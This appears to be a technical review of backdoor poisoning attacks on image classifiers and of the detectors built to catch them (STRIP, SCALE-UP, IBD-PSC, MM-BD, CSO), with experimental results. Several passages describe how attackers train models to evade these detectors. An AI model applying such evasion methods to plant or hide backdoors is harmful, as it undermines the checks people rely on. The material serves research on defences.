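In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the directions with the least variance are patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next. Such a pattern can be easy for a linear classifier to detect even when it is hard for people to see.

### Airplanes and automobiles

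For the main experiments, the researchers pooled all 12,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of airplanes and automobiles and used 80% of them for training. They poisoned 5% by adding the trigger to airplanes and relabelling them as automobiles. The trigger was a 2-by-2-pixel patch in the top left corner, added equally to all three colour channels. They tried 20 training strengths from 0 to 1.5 and always tested at 0.5. Since the patch changes 12 pixel values, a strength of 0.5 raises each by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a strength of 1.5 by about 0.43.

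The first model was logistic regression, which the theory covers. It was trained 25 times each on the real photographs and on Gaussian surrogates, artificial data with the same class means and covariance. On the photographs, clean accuracy rose steadily with the trigger strength used in training, while the trigger alignment rose to a peak and then fell. The surrogate results and the curves computed from the theory both closely matched the results on the photographs. This is good evidence that the Gaussian assumption introduces little error here, even though photographs are far from Gaussian.

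The second model was a ResNet-18, trained for 50 epochs on each of 25 random splits. As with the first model, clean accuracy increased with training strength, while attack success peaked and then declined. In a separate test, the researchers set both strengths to 0.5 and replaced the patch with 20 different principal axes of the image data, from the most to the least variable. The attack worked best along axes with low variance.

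| Result | Squared loss | Other convex losses | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The response to a fixed test trigger peaks at a finite training strength | Proof of a single peak, with its location | Proof that a peak exists | Observation |
| Clean performance improves with training strength | Proof for the clean alignment | Partial proofs for the clean alignment, with unlimited data | Observation |
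| Low-variance directions suit the trigger best | Proof | Observation for logistic regression | Observation |

The ResNet-18 results match the theory's predictions, but they don't show that the same mechanism is at work. A deep network has no single trigger alignment, and it could produce the same decline in another way. If it learns only from bold patches, a ReLU unit may develop a threshold that a patch of strength 0.5 never reaches, which cannot happen in a linear model. The evidence also comes from one architecture and one pair of classes. (Other ResNet-18 experiments on CIFAR-10, in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (2025), likewise found that attack success depends heavily on how the attacker pairs training and test opacities.)

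### Separation from clean data

An earlier theory seems to contradict all this. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, conclude that a larger trigger makes a more successful attack. The difference is that they use the same trigger in training and at test time. Setting $\alpha_{\text{test}} = \alpha$ in the formula above gives a trigger contribution of

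$$\alpha h_v = \frac{A\alpha^2}{B + C\alpha^2},$$

which never declines. Both theories therefore favour a strong trigger when the attacker can use it at full strength in both places.

The 2023 theory is not limited to linear models. The attacker shifts each training example by a fixed trigger $\eta$ with probability $\rho$ and gives it the target label. Measuring error as the absolute difference between predicted and true class probabilities, the upper bounds become

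$$\text{clean error} \le \frac{r + h}{1-\rho}, \qquad \text{triggered error} \le \frac{r + h}{\rho}.$$

The term $r$ is the learner's ordinary error on the poisoned mixture, which usually shrinks with more data. The term $h$ measures overlap. It is the probability that a clean example lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class mean, measured along the trigger's direction, and it takes the larger value of the two classes. (The bounds also require the trigger to be long compared with any part of the class difference that lies in its direction.)

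In this account, the trigger overrides the clean evidence by moving the input to a region where nearly all the training examples have the attacker's label. A flexible learner can fit that label there and still fit the correct labels among the clean examples, with no tradeoff between the two.

If the clean classes are Gaussian, the overlap is smallest along the direction of least variance, which is also the direction Flynn and colleagues find. The trigger's length must then grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln n}$, because the ordinary error shrinks as $n$ grows and the overlap has to shrink with it. Going from a thousand to a million examples raises the required length by a factor of only about 1.4.

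According to the theorem, a trigger of any positive size succeeds if it lies along a direction in which the clean data do not vary. Wang, Kundu and colleagues offer this as an explanation for invisible triggers, since images tend to occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. But the theorem assumes that the learner's error falls as quickly on the poisoned data as it would on clean data. A linear model with fixed regularisation doesn't meet that condition for very faint triggers. Even with $s_v^2 = 0$, the formula gives a contribution roughly proportional to $\phi\alpha^2/\lambda$, which is tiny when $\alpha$ is tiny.

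Dividing by $\rho$ also makes the bound on triggered error weak when poisoning is rare. At 1% poisoning, the bound is 100 times $r + h$, which may be too loose to be useful even when the attack works well. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, note that the factor becomes $n$ with a single poisoned example. They add that the 2023 definition of success only requires the errors to stay within some constant factor of the clean model's error, so a poor attack could count as successful if the constant is large.

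The experiments behind the 2023 theory only partly support it. In a simulation with two-dimensional Gaussian classes, 100 training examples and 20% poisoning, longer trigger vectors lowered the error on triggered inputs, and the error was smallest when the trigger was perpendicular to the class difference. That was also the direction of least variance, so the simulation does not show which property helped.

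A test on real images varied the brightness of a BadNets-style corner patch. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, raising the patch's pixel value from 15 to 30 (out of 255) increased accuracy on the attacker's label from 87% to 99%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 90% to 93%, which is the direction Flynn and colleagues' theory predicts.

The researchers also compared four attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that three stealthier ones changed low-variance dimensions more than BadNets did. But they divided each change by the dimension's standard deviation, which inflates changes in low-variance dimensions. The comparison also does not show that these changes caused the attacks to succeed.

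### A single poisoned example

The decline past the peak matters only if the trigger's strength at test time is limited. Peinemann and colleagues prove that one poisoned example can be enough to implant a backdoor when the attacker has no such limit.

Their simplest case is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-t)$, weighted by a constant $c$ against the penalty $\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2$. The poisoned example is the trigger alone: a random direction $u$ multiplied by a large strength $r$, with the target label. In a high-dimensional space, $u$ is nearly at right angles to every clean example. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest cosine between them and $R$ the maximum length of a clean example. If the trained model gave the poisoned example a score below 1, the condition for a minimum of the loss would imply

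$$w\cdot(ru) \;\ge\; c\,r^2 - c\,n\,\varepsilon R\, r .$$

The first term is the poisoned example's effect on the weights, and the second is the maximum amount by which all $n$ clean examples together can offset it. Once $r$ is large enough for the right side to exceed 1, the score cannot be below 1.

At test time the attacker multiplies the poisoned example by $B$ and adds the result to the input. $B$ now denotes the largest absolute score that the model gives any clean input. The trigger then contributes at least $B$ to the score, which cancels the strongest clean evidence for the other class.

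In the worst case, the required strength $r$ grows in proportion to the size of the training set. On real datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack reached 100% success at much lower strengths. The proof does not cover whether a filter for unusual training data would remove such an example before training.

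## Tests that mix triggered inputs with competing evidence

A high attack success rate shows that a network usually predicts the target class on triggered images, but not by how large a margin. One way to test this without examining the network's internals is to add evidence for other classes and check whether the prediction changes. Researchers devised these tests to detect triggered inputs while a network is in use, but the results also indicate how strongly a trigger controls the prediction.

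### Blending with clean images

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, start from the fact that most triggers work on any image. Their test needs the network's output probabilities and a small stock of clean images, but no knowledge of the trigger. For each incoming image, the defender takes four steps:

1. Make $N$ copies and blend each one with a different clean image, drawn at random.
2. Run the blends through the network and collect the class probabilities.
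3. Compute the entropy of each blend's probabilities and average the results.
4. Flag the image if the average falls below a threshold.

Writing $p_{n,c}$ for the probability of class $c$ on blend $n$, the average is

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c} p_{n,c}\log_2 p_{n,c}.$$

Entropy is 0 when the network gives one class all the probability. With ten classes, it peaks at about 3.3, when all are equally likely. To set the threshold, the defender runs the same procedure on clean images and fits a normal distribution to their entropies. The threshold is the value that a chosen share of clean images, such as 1%, would fall below.

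In one demonstration, a clean handwritten 8 was blended separately with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the network's predictions varied. When the same 8 had a white square in the corner, the network predicted 7, the attacker's target, for every blend. Gao and his co-authors also blended each of three triggered digits with 1,000 others, and every prediction was 7. $H$ does not measure this agreement between blends, because the entropy would also be near zero for a network that confidently predicted 5 for one blend and 3 for the next.

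The main experiments used 100 blends per image, with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each attack. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

| Dataset | Trigger | Mean entropy of clean images | Triggered images missed at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Nine-pixel square | 0.196 | 1.85% |
| MNIST | Heart the size of the image | 0.189 | 0% |
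| CIFAR-10 | Small pattern | 0.97 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large pattern | 1.11 | 0% |
| GTSRB | Small pattern | 0.53 | 0% |

For the small CIFAR-10 trigger, the lowest entropy among clean images was 0.029 and the highest among triggered images was $7.74\times10^{-9}$. For the large trigger, these values were 0.092 and 0.005. The MNIST square caused the network to misclassify 99.86% of triggered digits, so most of the 1.85% that the test missed were successful attacks. On these digits, the trigger determined the network's prediction for the original image but left its predictions for the blends less certain.

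### Why low entropy indicates domination

In a linear classifier, the logits of an equal blend are the averages of the two images' logits. The target therefore beats class $j$ on a blend of a triggered image $\tilde x$ and a clean image $x'$ when

$$g_t(\tilde x) - g_j(\tilde x) \;>\; g_j(x') - g_t(x').$$

For the target class to win an equal blend of a triggered image and a clean one, its lead on the triggered image has to exceed the other class's lead on the clean one. In the invented classifier from earlier, truck beats dog by 5 points at a trigger activation of 6. If we blend that picture with a second dog photograph, on which dog leads truck by 7, the leads average out and dog wins by 1. At an activation of 20, truck leads by 33 points and wins the blend by 13. Requiring the target to win a hundred random blends is therefore much stricter than requiring it to win once.

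Deep networks don't average logits this way, but the measured entropies still set a minimum for the target's lead. The least certain of the 2,000 triggered images had an average entropy of $7.74\times10^{-9}$ over 100 blends, so no single blend can exceed $7.74\times10^{-7}$. The winning class must therefore hold all but about 3 parts in 100 million of the probability, which takes a lead of at least 17 points over every rival. Chen and colleagues' 0.85 threshold required a lead of about 1.7. The large trigger was less dominant. Its entropy of 0.005 corresponds to a lead of about 8 points if all the blends are alike.

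An attacker can train this dominance away. Gao and his co-authors blended each of 600 poisoned images with ten clean ones, gave the blends random labels and added them to the training set. The attack still worked on 99.95% of ordinary triggered images, but triggered and clean inputs now had similar entropies under blending. Overriding the evidence in one image therefore doesn't require a trigger that can also override the evidence in a second. (The manipulation left a trace, because the entropies of clean images rose above 3, close to the maximum.)

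### Amplifying the pixels

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, multiply every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, clip the results to the allowed range and count how often the predicted label stays the same:

$$\text{SPC}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}\mathbf{1}\{C(n x) = C(x)\},$$

where $C$ is the network's predicted label and $S$ the set of multipliers. A high score marks the image as suspicious. The test needs only labels, not probabilities.

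Brightening an image adds no evidence for a competing class. In a network of weighted sums and ReLUs without biases, multiplying the input by 3 would multiply every logit by 3 and leave the predicted class unchanged, with or without a trigger. Clean predictions change because real networks have biases and because clipping turns bright areas white. The test therefore measures how well a prediction withstands distortion, which is related to the target class's margin over other classes but doesn't directly estimate it.

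Guo and colleagues measure detection by AUROC, the probability that a random triggered image gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. On CIFAR-10, pixel scaling scored 0.971 for an ordinary patch, 0.918 for WaNet, which warps the whole image slightly, and 0.945 for ISSBA, which hides different noise in every image. STRIP scored 0.989, 0.475 and 0.498 on the same three attacks.

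With only 0.4% of the training data poisoned, the patch attack worked on fewer than 70% of triggered images. The AUROC was still above 0.95 for the images that fooled the network, but only above 0.8 for all triggered images. Stable predictions are therefore more closely associated with a successful override than with the presence of a trigger.

How well the test works also depends on the kind of distortion. When the researchers added random noise instead of scaling the pixels, the AUROC was still 0.939 for the patch but fell to 0.497 for WaNet and 0.421 for ISSBA. An attacker can also train the model to evade the test by including scaled triggered images with their true labels. This reduced the AUROC to 0.467, but mild noise was then enough to disable the backdoor.

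The accompanying theorem explains little of this. It describes how kernel regression, which predicts from the labels of nearby training examples, behaves as the number of poisoned examples approaches the number of clean ones. The main experiments used neural networks trained on data that was 5–10% poisoned.

### Amplifying the network

*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) amplifies parameters in the network's batch-normalisation layers instead of changing the image. These layers standardise each feature, multiply it by a learned scale and add a learned shift. The method requires access to the weights, but it still measures an output probability.

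The defender multiplies the learned scale and shift in the network's batch normalization layers by 1.5, starting with the last such layer and working backwards until the network misclassifies more than 60% of a small clean sample. From there, the defender amplifies one more layer at a time to produce five altered networks. If these networks assign an average probability above 0.9 to the label the original network predicted for an image, the defender flags that image.

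On CIFAR-10, this test scored at least 0.97 against all seven attacks in the main comparison. But a triggered image may keep its label for a reason largely unrelated to its trigger. Assuming that features follow a mixture of Gaussians, Hou and colleagues argue that the target class has the most widely spread features in a backdoored network. The network then assigns any sufficiently long feature vector to the target class, even without a trigger.

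Their experiments partly confirm this. In a network with an ordinary patch backdoor, amplifying the first normalisation layer tenfold sent every clean image to the target class. In a network with Adap-Patch, a backdoor designed to evade detection, even a factor of 100,000 sent fewer than 0.5% of clean images to the target class.

False alarms also suggest a general bias towards the target class. In the WaNet network, the parameter test flagged 69% of clean images from the target class but only 8% of those from other classes. For pixel scaling on the ordinary patch network, the figures were 73% and 29%. But the parameter test flagged only 0.2% of clean target-class images in the patch network, so such a bias can't explain why triggered predictions stayed stable in that test.

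### Triggers that depend on the rest of the image

Hou and colleagues ran all three tests on the same CIFAR-10 attacks, which makes the failures easier to compare:

| Attack | Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Same small patch in every image | 0.931 | 0.962 | 1.000 |
| Blend | Same transparent pattern in every image | 0.453 | 0.644 | 0.998 |
| IAD | Pattern generated for each image | 0.962 | 0.967 | 0.983 |
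| ISSBA | Invisible noise generated for each image | 0.364 | 0.942 | 1.000 |
| WaNet | Slight warp of the whole image | 0.469 | 0.672 | 0.984 |
| TaCT | Works only on chosen source classes | 0.431 | 0.614 | 0.986 |

A source-specific trigger such as TaCT's works only on images from certain classes. To create one, the attacker also puts the trigger on images from the other classes but leaves their labels correct. Gao and his co-authors built a version with seven source classes and "horse" as the target. It succeeded on 98.2% of triggered images from the source classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks.

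Blending a triggered cat with a ship weakens the attack because the ship's features support the class "ship". They also reduce the trigger's contribution, because the network has learned to ignore the trigger on ships. Triggered and clean images still had different entropy distributions, but a defender without triggered examples would not know where to set the threshold between them.

Pixel scaling has produced conflicting results. Guo and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.971 against a source-specific attack, far above the 0.614 for TaCT. The gap may reflect how thoroughly each network learned to ignore the trigger on other classes. Guo and colleagues also report 0.971 for the ordinary patch, which would fit a source-specific attack that behaved much like an ordinary one.

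A backdoor can depend on a condition other than the input's class. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, built triggers that work only when the input also contains a harmless feature such as rain. On traffic signs, the STRIP defense missed all of them at a 1% false-alarm rate.

In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) trained an encoder to hide a short string in each image as faint noise, so that every image got its own trigger. To test whether these ISSBA triggers were interchangeable, they added the noise made for one image to another. Attack success fell from 99.5% to 23.3% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, but only from 100% to 98.1% on a set of celebrity faces, perhaps because faces resemble one another. The network can therefore respond to something the triggers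 share even when their pixels differ.

### Triggers that the test damages

Li and colleagues attribute STRIP's failure on ISSBA to the trigger being different in every image, but results on two other attacks make that explanation doubtful. STRIP detected IAD, which also generates a new pattern for each image, with an AUROC of 0.962, and it did no better than chance on Blend, which uses the same pattern every time.

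Damage to the trigger is a more likely explanation for several of these failures. Blending fades the triggered image as well as covering it with another, so a faint pattern may become too weak to activate the backdoor. A blend of a warped picture with an unwarped one contains both sets of edges, which may hide the warp. The test then changes the trigger's strength and the competing evidence at the same time, and a failure can't show which change mattered. (Experiments that only fade the trigger separate the two.)

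A trigger's faintness alone does not determine the outcome, though. When Gao et al. covered whole CIFAR-10 images with a Hello Kitty picture at 70% transparency, STRIP separated triggered from clean images perfectly. The gap was narrow: the highest entropy for a triggered image was 0.0024, and the lowest for a clean image was 0.0035.

Pixel scaling can also erase a trigger. A white square disappears when scaling turns the area around it white. Clean images made up of pure black and white pixels cause the opposite problem. Scaling leaves them unchanged, so their predictions stay the same without any trigger. This may be one reason why Guo and colleagues found that their test can fail on MNIST. They attribute the failure to networks also overfitting the clean images in such simple datasets.

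Triggers with near-perfect attack success rates can therefore differ greatly in how much competing evidence they override. The small CIFAR-10 trigger in *STRIP* overrode almost anything the researchers blended with it, while a source-specific trigger reliably overrides only the kinds of evidence that the attacker trained the model to ignore when the trigger is present.

### Different mechanisms with the same outputs

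None of these tests can identify the units or weights behind an override. In the invented example, raising truck's logit by 12 points gives exactly the same probabilities as lowering dog's and cat's by 12 points each, so a test based on probabilities or labels can't distinguish boosting from suppression.

The parameter test changes the network directly, but it scales entire layers, so it doesn't isolate the units that respond to the trigger. A stable prediction also doesn't show whether the trigger outweighed the clean evidence or suppressed it.

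## Abnormally large margins for the target class

Blending and brightening tests start from an image that may carry the trigger. A defender who has only the network can instead search for the input that gives each class its largest margin over the next-highest-scoring class, then compare these margins. *MM-BD* uses this method to detect backdoors, on the expectation that the target class can reach a much larger margin than any other class.

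### Searching for the largest margin

The maximum margin of class $c$ is

$$r_c = \max_{x\in\mathcal X}\Big[g_c(x) - \max_{k\neq c} g_k(x)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal X$ is the set of allowed images, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. No one can try every image, so Wang and colleagues use gradient ascent:

1. Start from an image of random pixel values.
2. Work out how class $c$'s margin changes with each pixel, and move all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises it.
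3. Return any pixel that has left the allowed range to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat until a step changes the margin by less than one part in 100,000.

The search runs from 30 random starts per class and keeps the largest result. It doesn't require clean images or a guess about what the trigger looks like.

A triggered image is an allowed input, so the true $r_t$ is at least as large as the target's margin on any triggered image. But the image that the search finds need not contain the trigger, and the target's margin on triggered images may be much smaller than $r_t$. The search can also stop at a local maximum and underestimate $r_t$.

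Since rescaling the final layer changes every $r_c$ but no prediction, the detector compares maximum margins only within the same network. It sets aside the largest value, $r_{\max}$, and fits a Gamma distribution (a skewed curve over positive numbers) to the remaining $K-1$, where $K$ is the number of classes. If $H_0(r)$ is the fitted probability that an ordinary class has a maximum margin of at most $r$, the p-value is

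$$p = 1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}.$$

The exponent corrects for testing the largest of many values. A p-value below 0.05 counts as a detection, and the detector labels the class with the largest margin as the target.

In an invented example, nine classes have maximum margins averaging 40, with a standard deviation of 5. If the tenth class has a maximum margin of 52, its p-value is about 0.11, so the network passes even though that margin is well above the average. At 60, the p-value is about 0.002 and the test flags the network. With ten classes, the largest margin must exceed the 99.4th percentile of the fitted curve to raise an alarm.

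Wang and colleagues plotted the two-dimensional toy problem described earlier, and the target class's peak stood out more clearly with 100 poisoned points than with 10, although 10 were enough for 92% attack success. The peak can apparently keep growing as poisoned points are added, even after the trigger works on nearly every input.

### Boosting and suppression

A margin grows when the target logit rises (boosting) or when the others fall (suppression). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues compared a clean CIFAR-10 network with one that had a one-pixel backdoor for the class "deer". In each network, they searched for the image with the highest deer logit. The backdoor raised the deer logit, and the other logits were well below their values in the clean network, although the search did not try to lower them. The researchers consider suppression more important for detection, because the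 boost alone may not look unusual.

The result covers only one pair of networks, and the images came from a search, so it doesn't measure what the trigger does to a photograph. Raw logits from two networks are also hard to compare, since adding a constant to all of a network's logits changes none of its predictions. Finding no suppression at all would still be surprising, because the usual training loss pushes the labelled class's logit up and every other logit down on each example.

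The detector searches for the largest margin, not the largest logit, because a logit search would produce false outliers in clean networks. In a clean network trained on TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), the image with the highest "plunger" logit also had a high "drumstick" logit, probably because the objects look alike. Many classes have a similar neighbour, so a logit search would give them small margins. The few without one would have larger margins and look like outliers.

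### Detection by trigger and dataset

The main experiments used a different architecture for each dataset, and each attack had one target class. For most attacks, Wang and colleagues trained 30 backdoored networks. The table shows the share of backdoored networks for which the detector both raised an alarm and identified the correct target class.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, one source class | CIFAR-10, nine source classes | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
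|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard over the whole image | 87% | 90% | 60% | 73% | – |
| One brightened pixel | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Patch of random noise | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Patch of a single colour | 77% | 100% | 90% | 87% | – |
| Patch at 20% opacity | 87% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Clean networks that passed | 87% | 87% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

(The TinyImageNet figures, two of the CIFAR-100 figures and the GTSRB figure for noise patches come from only ten networks each.)

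Detectors that try to reconstruct the trigger were much less consistent. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a small patch that sends any image to one class, found over 90% of the noise patches on CIFAR-10 and every chessboard with nine source classes, but only about a third of the 20%-opacity patches. PT-RED, which looks for a faint additive pattern, found nearly all the chessboards and single pixels but fewer than a quarter of the opaque patches. The large margin appears with all five triggers, which suggests that it comes from how the network learns a repeated pattern rather than from the pattern's shape.

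On CIFAR-10, the average detection rate was 98% for backdoors with nine source classes and 85% for those with one. A trigger that has to override nine kinds of clean evidence may need to produce a stronger and more general response.

A more successful trigger is not necessarily easier to detect. With nine source classes, the chessboard trigger worked on 99.9% of triggered images and the single-pixel trigger on 91.3%. Yet the detector caught every network with the single-pixel trigger and missed a tenth of those with the chessboard trigger, which changes each affected pixel by only 3 out of 255.

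Wang and colleagues also tested the detector on speech recordings and point clouds (objects recorded as sets of points in space). In speech recognition, the trigger replaced 40 of a recording's 8,000 samples, and the detector caught all ten backdoored networks and passed all ten clean ones. For point clouds, the trigger was a small cluster of extra points, such as a ball that a pedestrian might carry. It worked on 99% of objects, but the detector caught only seven of ten backdoored networks and wrongly flagged two of ten clean ones. The researchers suspect natural backdoors, which are universal patterns that can cause misclassification even in a clean point-cloud network.

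In an all-to-all attack, every class is both a source and a target, so there are no non-target classes to fit the curve to. Wang and colleagues trained ten such networks on CIFAR-10 and compared their maximum margins with those of ten clean networks. The two groups barely overlapped. For false-alarm rates up to 25%, the area under the detection curve was 0.247 out of a possible 0.25. Target classes therefore have large margins compared with classes in clean networks, as well as with other classes in the same network. But a defender would need clean networks for the same task to set the threshold.

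### How the signature relates to attack success

If the large margin comes from what the network learns about the trigger, the margin should be smaller when the attack is weaker. A series of clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 fits this prediction. The poisoned share in these attacks is presumably a percentage of the target class's images, since a clean-label attack poisons only that class, which makes up 10% of the dataset.

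| Poisoned share | Attack success rate | Networks detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 11% | 1 of 10 |
| 1.5% | 65% | 6 of 10 |
| 6% | 88% | 8 of 10 |
| 25% | 94% | 10 of 10 |

Attack success and the amount of poison rise together here, so we can't tell from this series which of them enlarges the margin. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) comes closer to separating them, because it uses about the smallest poisoned share that still gave each attack a success rate near 90%. One attack it tests, Bpp, uses a slight reduction in the number of colour levels as its trigger. With 1% of the training data poisoned, Bpp worked on 99.6% of triggered images, yet *MM-BD*'s detector never found it. The detector found Bpp in 66% of trials when 10% of the data was poisoned.

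The two groups also disagree about clean-label attacks. At an attack success rate of about 88%, Wang and colleagues detected 80% of networks, while Yang and colleagues detected 30%. Within one attack, more poison tends to raise both the success rate and the margin, but the success rate alone predicts the margin poorly.

Training with differential privacy is another test of the link, because it caps each training example's influence on the weights and adds random noise, which should limit overfitting to the trigger. Wang and colleagues trained five CIFAR-10 networks this way with a noise-patch backdoor. Clean accuracy fell to 58%, and the maximum margins of all classes shrank considerably. But the attack still worked on 88% of triggered images, and the detector flagged all five networks because the target class's margin was still an outlier. Stronger noise would have disabled the attack.

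An attacker who controls training can remove the abnormally large margin while keeping a high attack success rate, as Wang and colleagues confirmed against their own detector. *Checkerboard* (2026) and Ma and colleagues both describe other working backdoors that the detector misses. An abnormal margin is therefore common in backdoored networks but not required for override. The target class only has to beat the other classes on triggered images, and a margin within the range of an ordinary class is enough.

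### Large margins without a backdoor

A clean network can also have an abnormal margin. The 0.05 threshold should produce false alarms in about 5% of clean networks, but on CIFAR-10 the rate was 11 to 13%. Wang and colleagues attribute the excess to the curve being fitted to only nine values when there are ten classes. Excluding the largest value probably adds to the false alarms, because in a clean network that value is part of the normal variation, and the curve is too narrow without it. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 removed the false alarms but reduced detection from 91% to 82%.

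Class imbalance is a more systematic cause. Wang and colleagues trained clean CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 pictures of each class except trucks, which had more. The detector flagged these networks only when the surplus of trucks was severe.

Poisoning adds examples to the target class, so class imbalance alone might explain the large-margin signature. To test this, the researchers built a poisoned training set with 4,000 examples per class. The p-value was still $2.7\times10^{-7}$, so the signature can appear without imbalance, at least in that network.

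A clean network was also trained with an added reward for a large maximum margin in the truck class. It had normal accuracy (91.4%) and no trigger, but its p-value was $1.2\times10^{-11}$, far lower than that of the balanced backdoored network. An honest developer has no reason to train this way, but the experiment shows that a network can have an enormous margin somewhere in its input space without a planted pattern that exploits it.

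In practice, a more common problem may be a class that is easy to tell apart from the others. Yang and colleagues point out that the distinctive features of such a class can give it an extreme margin in a clean network, which causes a false alarm. In a backdoored network, the same class can have a margin comparable to the target's, so the target no longer stands out and the detector misses the attack.

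### Suppressing each class's own features

Yang and colleagues observe that the target class's margin can come from both its ordinary features and the trigger, while other classes have only their ordinary features. Their method, class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), repeats the search while discouraging the use of the tested class's ordinary features. Most classes should then lose much of their margin, while the target keeps the part that comes from the trigger.

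They motivate the idea with a linear classifier. Suppose that each ordinary class's weight vector is a sum of positive multiples of its own training images, and that the target's vector also includes a multiple of a poisoned image. For each class $k$, the defender looks for the unit-length input $z$ with the highest score among those at right angles to all of that class's clean images $x_i$:

$$\ell_k = \max_z\; w_k\cdot z \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert z\rVert = 1,\;\; z\cdot x_i = 0 \text{ for every } i .$$

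For an ordinary class, every term in $w_k\cdot z$ is zero, so $\ell_k = 0$. For the target class, $\ell_t$ is positive because a part of the poisoned image remains that no combination of clean target images can reproduce.

These assumptions are strong. Training a classifier with several classes usually also subtracts other classes' images from $w_k$, and those terms would not vanish. The constraint may also leave nothing to search when there are many images. CIFAR-10, for example, has 5,000 training images per class but only 3,072 pixel values per image, so the images of one class could easily span the whole space.

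The version for deep networks replaces the strict constraint with a penalty and needs only about ten clean images per class. It first learns a mask $v_t$ over the features $S(x)$ in the last convolutional layer. The mask keeps the features from which the network can recognise class $t$ and drops the rest. The penalty for a candidate input $z$ is its average similarity to those features,

$$C_t(z) = \frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}\max\big(0,\ \cos(S(z),\, v_t\odot S(x))\big),$$

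where $D_t$ is the set of clean images from class $t$. Gradient ascent then maximises the margin minus $\lambda C_t(z)$, with $\lambda = 400$ so that the two terms are of similar size. The outlier test uses the margin that this search reaches.

The gains were largest for attacks with one source class, where the original detector did poorly. Each figure below covers ten CIFAR-10 networks, with five runs of the detector on each. The mixed-label attacks, like TaCT, also include correctly labelled triggered images from other classes.

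| Attack with one source class | Attack success rate | Detected by MM-BD | Detected with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 92% | 66% | 96% |
| Noise patch, mixed labels | 92% | 40% | 70% |
| Chessboard | 91% | 32% | 78% |
| Chessboard, mixed labels | 94% | 0% | 66% |
| One pixel | 93% | 68% | 100% |
| One pixel, mixed labels | 92% | 20% | 94% |
| WaNet (slight warp) | 91% | 0% | 20% |
| IAD (pattern generated for each image) | 87% | 10% | 48% |
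| Bpp (fewer colour levels) | 100% | 0% | 36% |

False alarms on clean networks fell from 14% to 4% on CIFAR-10, from 24% to 14% on GTSRB, and from 22% to 12% on TinyImageNet. Maximising the logit instead of the margin found only 46% of the one-pixel backdoors with mixed labels, compared with 94% for the margin. This supports counting how much a backdoor suppresses the other classes as well as how much it boosts the target class.

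(The poisoned shares that Yang and colleagues give for some attacks with nine source classes are doubtful. The success rates and accuracies for four of them match those in *MM-BD* to two decimal places, although the two papers list different amounts of poison.)

The mixed-label rows show that a trigger can override one class's evidence about equally well with a much smaller signature. With the ordinary one-pixel trigger, the network also assigned the target class to 36% of images from classes the attacker had not chosen. With mixed labels, this fell to 4%, and the original detector's success fell from 68% to 20%. A large maximum margin may therefore partly reflect how indiscriminately the trigger works.

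To check that triggers and ordinary class features are separable, Yang and colleagues measured how closely image features align with those of the target class, where 1 is perfect alignment. Pairs of clean target-class images scored between 0.50 and 0.77, depending on the network, while clean images from the source classes scored between 0.24 and 0.39. In six of eight attacks, adding the trigger did not raise the source images' score. With the noise patch, for example, it fell from 0.39 to 0.32. The network then classifies the image as a truck, the target class, even though its features are no more like those of real trucks than before.

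Part of that drop could be an artefact, because a large new component in the features lowers their alignment with everything else. For IAD and Bpp, however, the trigger raised the score from about 0.25 to about 0.6, so these triggers seem to imitate the target class. This might explain why CSO often misses them, but WaNet is even harder to detect and doesn't show this imitation. In another test, Yang and colleagues blended parts of a dog's face into other pictures as a trigger for "dog". The alignment reached 0.64 at the highest opacity, but CSO still detected 90% of the attacks.

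### Tests by other groups

*MM-BD* lists author affiliations with Pennsylvania State University and a company, Anomalee. Yang and colleagues list the same affiliations, and two of them also worked on *MM-BD*. Results from outside this group are more mixed.

*LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) tested the original detector on backdoored networks spanning four architectures and four datasets. The detector ranked the true target class first in 80% of them. On GTSRB, it succeeded every time with two architectures, half the time with a third and never with the fourth. These networks had 20% of their training data poisoned, and Arazzi and Nocera estimate that the target class made up about 28% of the training set, so some of the successes may reflect class imbalance. Naming the most likely target is also easier than deciding whether a network has a backdoor.

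Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2025), in *No Trust Issues Here*, entered an international contest that required this harder decision. The organisers mixed clean networks with backdoored ones, some of which had clean-label or image-specific triggers. The original detector classified about 60% of the networks correctly. Nafisi and colleagues raised this to 78% by starting from real images, searching over the activations of an early layer instead of the pixels, and fitting an exponential curve instead of the Gamma. The winning team reached 79%.

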